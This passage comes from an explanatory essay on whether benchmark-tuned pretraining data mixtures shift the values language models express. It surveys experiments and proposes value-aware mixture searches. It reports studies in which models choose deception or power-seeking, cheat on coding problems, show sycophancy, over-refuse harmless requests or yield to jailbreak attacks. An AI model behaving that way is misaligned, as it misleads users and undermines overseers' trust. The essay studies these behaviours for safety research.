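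The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found something similar with offensive language. They trained one-billion-parameter models on different proportions of toxic text. More toxic text made the base models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards, with less damage to other abilities. They attribute this to the models' internal representation of toxicity, which became more distinct from other features as the share of toxic text rose. Adding more of one kind of text can therefore have opposite effects on the base model and the finished assistant.

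The timing of the text also matters. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, the resulting model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had received about ten times as many such tokens throughout. A mixture that developers tune only for the last part of pretraining could therefore affect behaviour out of proportion to its number of tokens.

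Fine-tuning can also change a model's expressed opinions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions during post-training. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the questions covered 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. Another language model judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

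Researchers compared fine-tuning on two common datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, and about 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive. On immigration, WildChat raised a small Llama model's average probability of answering neutrally by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

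The Llama and Qwen models came from different developers and had different pretraining data, but the same fine-tuning data moved them in the same direction. This suggests that fine-tuning can outweigh differences in pretraining on the topics it covers. Developers mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these opinions were also a side effect.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimization after fine-tuning changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets usually express similar views. This is somewhat overstated for some topics, such as climate change, where one of the three methods they tested raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, another method raised support for immigration by 0.53. The third, which penalizes departures from the fine-tuned model,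 still had almost no effect.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result for much larger models. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model behaved much alike in moral dilemmas, refusals of harmful requests and opportunities to cheat on a coding problem. The researchers warn against assuming the same holds for other model families. They also didn't separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, so either could be responsible for most of the behaviour.

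A model may distinguish between moral concerns before any post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the internal activity of pretrained models and finds a separate pattern for each of five concerns from moral psychology, including authority, loyalty and sanctity. Post-training altered these patterns but did not create them. In one Llama model, for example, the rate at which a pattern's direction was reversed fell from 33% to 4%. These results concern whether models can distinguish these concerns, not whether they endorse them.

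A difference from pretraining can survive post-training on other topics, as it did in the experiment on well-behaved AI. But fine-tuning examples that cover a topic can change the model's answers on it within a small fraction of the training.

### How stable the measurements are

The mixture's effect on values will be hard to measure if a model's answers depend heavily on the situation. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five post-trained models make more than 1.2 million choices between two options. They set the same choice in four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script) and also asked it as a question on its own.

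In one experiment, researchers asked five models which of two countries has cooler people, a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy, among other things. They compared each model's choices on each question across every pair of tasks. The task significantly changed the choices in 37% of these comparisons, and in 31% of those where the question had an objective answer. Llama-3.1-8B's choices changed least with the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's changed most. All five models ranked countries in the Global North relatively higher when they received only the question, as in most earlier tests.

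Another experiment measured how much the models valued 50 outcomes. The broad order stayed the same, but exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model valued one life in one region as much as two in another while writing an essay, a change of that size would make it value that life as much as about five while writing a news article.

A single measurement of a model's values is a poor guide to its general behavior, though researchers can still compare two models on the same questions in the same tasks. They would need to include several tasks, because a new mixture could change the values a model expresses in news articles but not in Reddit posts.

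### How large the effect could be

There are good reasons to expect almost no effect. In the Olmix experiment, the search left about 87% of the token allocation unchanged, and nothing in its score favoured one side of a dispute. Most text is also politically neutral, including about 94% to 96% of documents in the four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues sampled. A domain that loses half its weight, like the personal blogs in the earlier example, may still leave enough text for a large model to learn the opinions in it. The prompt then largely determines which opinions the model expresses.

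Post-training then pushes models with different histories towards the opinions in the fine-tuning data. Tice and colleagues' experiment on badly behaved AI is consistent with this. They added more than five billion tokens about exactly the behaviour they later tested, and bad choices rose by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. After post-training, the model behaved better than the ordinary one. Tuning a mixture for science questions should have smaller side effects, which could easily be too small to detect among the effects of wording, task and random variation.

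There are also substantial reasons to expect a real effect. Some searches change the mixture much more than Olmix did. For example, Wettig and colleagues' topic mixture for MMLU removed nearly all the text about family, friends and community. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, replacing 9% of the text changed the answers by 14 to 18 points, and adding 1% changed them by more than 30. A small amount of text can therefore change answers a lot if it is relevant to the question.

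Documents that take no political side can also convey values. A blog post about caring for an elderly parent would probably count as neutral in Ceron and colleagues' scheme, but it still expresses a view of what children owe their parents. Post-training may leave such views unchanged, because developers train their assistants on the problems they have thought of. They are more likely to check what an assistant says about immigration than how it weighs a friendship against a promotion. Even in the experiment on AI behaviour, the safety examples mainly concerned misuse and offensive language, while the test questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power.

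On this evidence, benchmark tuning probably has little effect on a model's left-right political position, because different corpora lean the same way and fine-tuning examples often cover political topics. An effect is more plausible for everyday moral and social judgements, where a mixture may remove most of the relevant text and post-training may replace little of it. This is an inference from experiments on other questions and could be wrong.

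### A test of the whole chain

Researchers could settle much of this by training models that differ only in their data mixtures and then measuring the models' values. They could begin without training anything, because the public WebOrganizer collection includes the corpus and classifiers that Wettig and colleagues used. They could use a stance classifier to measure the balance of opinion in each domain, then calculate how the published mixtures for MMLU and HellaSwag would change the overall balance. If it hardly changed on any issue, the choice of domains alone would be unlikely to shift models' political opinions.

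The collection also contains billion-parameter models trained on several of these mixtures, some with text selected for HellaSwag and others with text selected for both benchmarks. Another pair would help separate the effect of the FineWeb-Edu classifier from the effect of changing the mixture. One model was trained on text from the classifier, and the other on text from the same classifier with the proportions of topics and formats changed for the benchmarks. A first comparison of expressed values would require no new pretraining, but these appear to be single runs, so a difference between two models could be chance.

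A proper test would repeat every mixture with several random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the text. The model design, number of tokens and post-training would stay the same. At a minimum, researchers would compare the natural distribution with mixtures for MMLU, for HellaSwag and for both. Two further mixtures would make the results easier to interpret:

- A mixture that reassigns just as many tokens at random would show whether aiming at a benchmark has any effect beyond that of reweighting in general.
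- A mixture with some deliberately one-sided text would show whether the tests can detect a change in values at all.

The number of seeds determines how small an effect the test can detect. Suppose scores on some measure of values have a standard deviation of two points across repeated runs on one mixture. With three runs per mixture, the average scores of two mixtures would have to differ by about 4.5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With ten runs each, about 1.9 points would be enough.

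Ten runs per mixture would be feasible at this size. If training time rises in proportion to parameters times tokens, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 29 billion tokens needs about 150 hours on the chip that Tice and colleagues used. Running all six mixtures ten times would take roughly 9,000 hours, less than half the time for one of their larger models.

Values are harder to measure in such small models. Trhlik and colleagues left out models below about eight billion parameters because earlier work suggests that models that small lack coherent preferences. Researchers could compare the probabilities that a base model gives to two continuations expressing opposite judgements, rather than ask for its opinion. This works even when the model can't follow instructions. The measures should cover policy issues, moral dilemmas and everyday duties, each in several kinds of task. Researchers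 would need to choose the main measures in advance, because about one in 20 independent measures would be expected to pass a 5% significance test by chance.

After testing the base models, the researchers would fine-tune one copy of each on WildChat and another on Alpaca, then test them again. If a difference between the base models disappeared after fine-tuning on either dataset, that would mean post-training had overwritten it. If it remained with one dataset but not the other, its importance would depend on choices developers make after pretraining.

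A test on a small model might exaggerate the effect. The MMLU mixture leaves only about 30 million tokens about social life in a run of 29 billion. In a run of six trillion, the same share would be about six billion tokens, from which a large model might learn much of what the small one missed. Repeating the comparison at two or three model sizes would show whether the difference shrinks as models grow.

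## Including values in the measure of success

A developer who worries that a new mixture will shift the values a model expresses could add a test of those values to the mixture search, limit how much certain domains' shares can change, or leave the mixture alone and correct the model in post-training. Researchers have studied post-training extensively and have also tried rewriting the training documents. No published mixture search seems to include safety, toxicity or bias among its targets.

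*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists reducing bias and toxicity as a goal separate from performance, but notes that developers may care more about efficiency during pretraining. Liu and colleagues warn in RegMix's ethics statement that an optimized mixture may underrepresent some domains and produce biased results for them, but their search has no term that would prevent this.

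### A value test as an extra loss

In Olmix, Chen and colleagues minimize an average benchmark loss plus a penalty. A value test could enter as a third term:

minimize (1/n) Σ fᵢ(p) + λ Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) + μ v(p).

Here v(p) is the predicted loss on the value test, and μ is the weight the developer gives it. The loss could be the bits per byte of the developer's preferred moral judgement. The developer could fit v without new proxy runs by scoring the existing proxy models on the value test.

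The value test's weight matters a great deal. If the test were added to Olmix's 52 tasks with equal weight, it would make up less than 2% of the average. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* uses unequal weights to find either a balanced mixture or one specialized for mathematics, and a developer could weight a value test the same way.

The earlier example with science text and fiction shows what the weight does. Suppose a value test asks about duties to family, and fiction improves the result exactly as it improved story completion. The developer minimizes the exam loss plus μ times the value loss:

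| Weight μ | Share of fiction | Exam loss | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.868 | 1.500 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.951 | 1.403 |
| 1.5 | 47% | 1.091 | 1.289 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.217 | 1.217 |

Below a weight of about 0.74, the value test has no effect on the mixture, because adding more fiction always loses more on the exam than it gains on the value test. Above that, modest changes in the weight change the mixture a lot. A developer therefore can't assume that a reasonable-sounding weight protects anything.

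The fitted formula may also be wrong for values. Olmix's log-linear law makes each loss rise or fall steadily as text moves from one domain to another, so it cannot represent a case where a moderate amount works best. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) found such a case when it added safety data between pretraining and fine-tuning. As the share of unsafe prompts in that data rose, the trade-off between resisting attacks, avoiding needless refusals and general usefulness did not move in one direction. A log-linear search would tend to push that share towards an extreme. RegMix's decision trees could fit the curve but would need more proxy runs.

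### Limits on domain shares

A developer could instead draw up a list of value-laden domains and require, for each one,

(1 − δ)qⱼ ≤ pⱼ ≤ (1 + δ)qⱼ,

where qⱼ is its natural share. This is the same kind of condition as the cap on repetition, so Olmix's solver could handle it. With δ at 0.5, no listed domain could lose or gain more than half its share. In Wettig and colleagues' topic mixture for MMLU, text about social life would then keep 2.4% of the tokens instead of 0.1%, and literature about 2.5% instead of 1.5%. The limits would take back roughly 3% of the tokens from other topics.

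In the two-domain example with only the exam as a target, requiring 10% fiction raises the exam loss from 0.868 to 0.907, and requiring 20% raises it to 0.949. The 20% mixture is almost the same as the one with a value weight of 1. But a developer who sets a minimum rather than a value weight knows in advance how much fiction will remain, and can then work out how much the exam loss will rise. At 20%, each further percentage point of fiction raises the loss by about 0.0045.

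A limit doesn't require a test of values, but it protects only the amount of text, not its content. The developer also has to guess which domains carry values, and might list politics and religion but forget sport or parenting.

Limiting the trait itself would be more precise. If zⱼ is the fraction of domain j's text that has the trait, the developer can require the total Σ pⱼzⱼ to stay within a chosen range. In the earlier example with blogs, news and science, 49% of passages contained moral judgements, and doubling the share of science reduced this to 41%. If the developer allowed a fall of only two percentage points and kept the share of news fixed, science could rise from 20% to 25% instead of 40%. Exam scores could be much lower with this limit than without it, and the limit depends on a classifier that recognizes moral judgements reliably.

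### Changing the documents

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the training documents rather than searching for better domain weights. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and used two classifiers to rate web text from 0 (harmless) to 5. Another language model rewrote text rated 1 to 3 to explain the sensitive subject, for example by turning a page about a lynching postcard into a conversation between a parent and a child. The researchers turned text rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons.

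All the models also received safety training afterwards, and at that point they resisted attacks about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with no connection to safety, and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed:

| Pretraining text | Attack success | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K score |
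|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 7.0% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 5.7% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% | – | – |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% | 42.9% | 4.7% |

Warning tags on harmful passages, which can also steer the model away from such text while it writes, brought the rate down to 8.4%.

The benchmark average barely changed, but the GSM8K score fell by a third. Several of the other benchmarks are poor measures of lost ability, because models this small score close to guessing on them. On MMLU, for example, scores ranged from 27.1% to 28.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Maini and colleagues are also inconsistent about over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). They mention a modest increase in their introduction but report none in their results section.

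Keeping only the harmless text made the model easier to attack. The researchers think the model had not learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them, though random variation between training runs could explain part of the difference. If the researchers are right, a search that cut the most offensive domains could make the finished assistant less safe.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found the opposite pattern for social bias. The experiment used BabyLM, a small corpus for training language models, in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced bias significantly and harmed performance slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less. Rewriting the toxic sentences with another language model improved performance slightly but had surprisingly little effect on bias,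 possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

Model size may explain why these results differ, but the two experiments also measured different things. A model can have fewer prejudices and still comply with a request for malware. The best treatment of toxic text therefore depends on which test of values the developer chooses, just as the best topic mixture depends on the benchmark.

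*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that models can develop unsafe behaviour by combining what they learn from completely safe text. It proposes inserting regular reflections on safety into the pretraining text.

### Leaving the correction to post-training

If the developer chooses the mixture without including values in the measure of success, the pretrained model keeps its full benchmark gain. Correcting the assistant afterwards is much cheaper than pretraining again, and the developer can revise the correction when opinions about it change. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version of this approach. The developers filtered sexual content and personal information out of the corpus, but relied on post-training for most of their safety work. They trained one copy of the model for capability and another for safety, then trained a final model to learn from both.

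Post-training also requires choosing a data mixture, however. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) fine-tuned models on 4,000 harmful requests with safe replies, together with 4,000 to 20,000 general examples. Increasing the number of general examples preserved more of the models' other abilities but reduced the gain in safety.

More safety data does not always help. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data during fine-tuning on GSM8K and found that better safety generally came with more over-refusal. Adding more examples from the BeaverTails safety dataset made the models less safe, perhaps because the examples were noisy. A few examples from Aegis, another safety dataset, helped a lot, but adding more sometimes made attacks more successful.

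*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends treating safety and helpfulness as separate criteria instead of adding them with improvised weights. A developer would maximize helpfulness subject to a minimum level of safety. This avoids choosing μ, although someone still has to choose the minimum.

Later training can also undo the correction. When Maini and colleagues introduced their warning tags only during fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the maths training, compared with about 8% when the tags were used from pretraining onward. Post-training may also fail to correct shifts that developers did not think to test for.

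### A value test is also a proxy

The main objection to putting values into the objective is that the search would optimize a score, not the values themselves. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, then compared it with each model's rank on various safety tests. In this table, a positive correlation means that more capable models look safer:

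| Test | What it examines | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing ordinary moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ruthless behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

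The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS correlated more strongly with them than they typically did with each other. Tests of moral knowledge tended to correlate with capability, but tests of behavior often did not. A developer who added ETHICS to a mixture search might therefore just be adding another knowledge benchmark.

But the models in this comparison differed greatly in size and training, and ETHICS correlated almost as strongly with training compute. The correlation could be much weaker among proxies of equal size, and a developer could measure it directly from the proxy runs. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests a similar check of whether a safety score changes while capability stays constant. Two proxies with equal exam scores but different value scores would show that the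 value test measures something the exams don't.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, the social bias test among the 39 targets in the BETR experiments, agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ item, the model reads that John and Maria often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that it can't be determined, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

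Whether two benchmarks used the same answer format predicted their agreement better than whether they concerned the same concept. The probability a small proxy gives to a fixed answer may therefore poorly predict what a finished assistant writes freely about the same subject. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove the tests are bad, since a concept such as safety may have several unrelated parts.

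Some safety scores reward behaviour that nobody wants. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

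2π/(1 + π).

For R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690 without reading anything. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. A search that optimized this score could favour text that makes a model treat everything as suspicious.

A developer who tests whether a model refuses harmful requests should also test whether it refuses harmless ones, because Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more of the first also tend to refuse more of the second. The developer could also keep some value tests out of the search and use them only to check the result. But two tests may still fail to detect the same problem. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed consist of single exchanges, which would not detect a model that gives in only after repeated pressure.

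None of this means that omitting value tests is safer, because the objective then gives values a weight of zero.

### Whose values the test encodes

People seldom disagree about the right answer to an arithmetic question, even when a test has it wrong. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), safety tests measure concepts that depend on context and on a view of what ought to happen. CrowS-Pairs, for instance, takes its nine categories of bias from a US employment agency, so it omits caste, which matters a great deal in some other countries.

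Safety Pretraining trained its classifiers on harm ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which followed the researchers' instructions. A small change in the rater can have odd effects. One model that the researchers tried and rejected rated an article about motorized sunglasses 4 for harm, citing self-harm. Another rated an article about climate predictions 3, citing financial advice and harmful activity. Filtering with that second model would have removed some climate science from the corpus.

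The natural distribution of the corpus reflects whoever publishes most online, and every bound on a domain's share preserves that imbalance. Keeping the values already in the corpus is therefore not clearly more neutral than choosing a test. A developer could ask several groups to write or rate the value test and report the best mixture for each. If the mixtures were nearly the same, the groups' disagreement would matter little for this decision. If they differed, the developer would at least know which groups the chosen mixture favours.

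### How people combine success with custom

People also have more to go on than visible success. Hong, in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, models learners who consider a behaviour's payoff and its popularity at the same time. A learner watches n people, of whom n₁ use one technique and n₂ use another, with payoffs b₁ and b₂. If both techniques appear, the learner adopts the first with probability

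(n₁wₙ + b₁w_b) / (nwₙ + (b₁ + b₂)w_b),

where wₙ and w_b are the weights on popularity and payoff. Suppose that two hunters out of ten use a new arrow with a payoff of 3, and eight use an old one with a payoff of 1. With equal weights of 1, the chance of adopting the new arrow is 5/14, or 36%, compared with 20% for someone who copies a hunter at random.

If learners watch enough people, the first technique settles at a share of about b₁/(b₁ + b₂), here three quarters. Changing the two weights affects how fast the population reaches that share but hardly changes the share itself. In the mixture objective, by contrast, μ determines the final mixture.

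Hong then adds conformity by raising the count for the majority technique and lowering it for the minority one. An adjustment of 1 lowers the chance of adopting the new arrow to 4/14, or 29%. Hong concludes that an intermediate level of conformity may serve people best, because it keeps inferior techniques from spreading but still lets a clearly better one take over.

Olmix's penalty for moving away from the natural distribution plays a somewhat similar role. But when a hunting technique is common, many people have usually tried it and kept using it, so its popularity is evidence that it works. The amount of web text on a subject is weaker evidence of what a model should read, because it mainly reflects how much people like to write about that subject.

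Hong also mentions an earlier model in which learners compare payoffs first and follow the majority only if the payoffs tie. No source cited here applies this to data mixtures, but a developer could treat mixtures as tied when their predicted scores differ by less than the noise, then choose the one that changes the value-laden domains least. In the earlier example with both the exam and story completion as targets, the mixtures with 20% and 50% fiction differed by 0.016 in average loss. If the predictions were accurate only to within 0.02, the developer could keep half the mixture as fiction with no detectable increase in loss. This rule would not keep a domain whose removal clearly raised the score.
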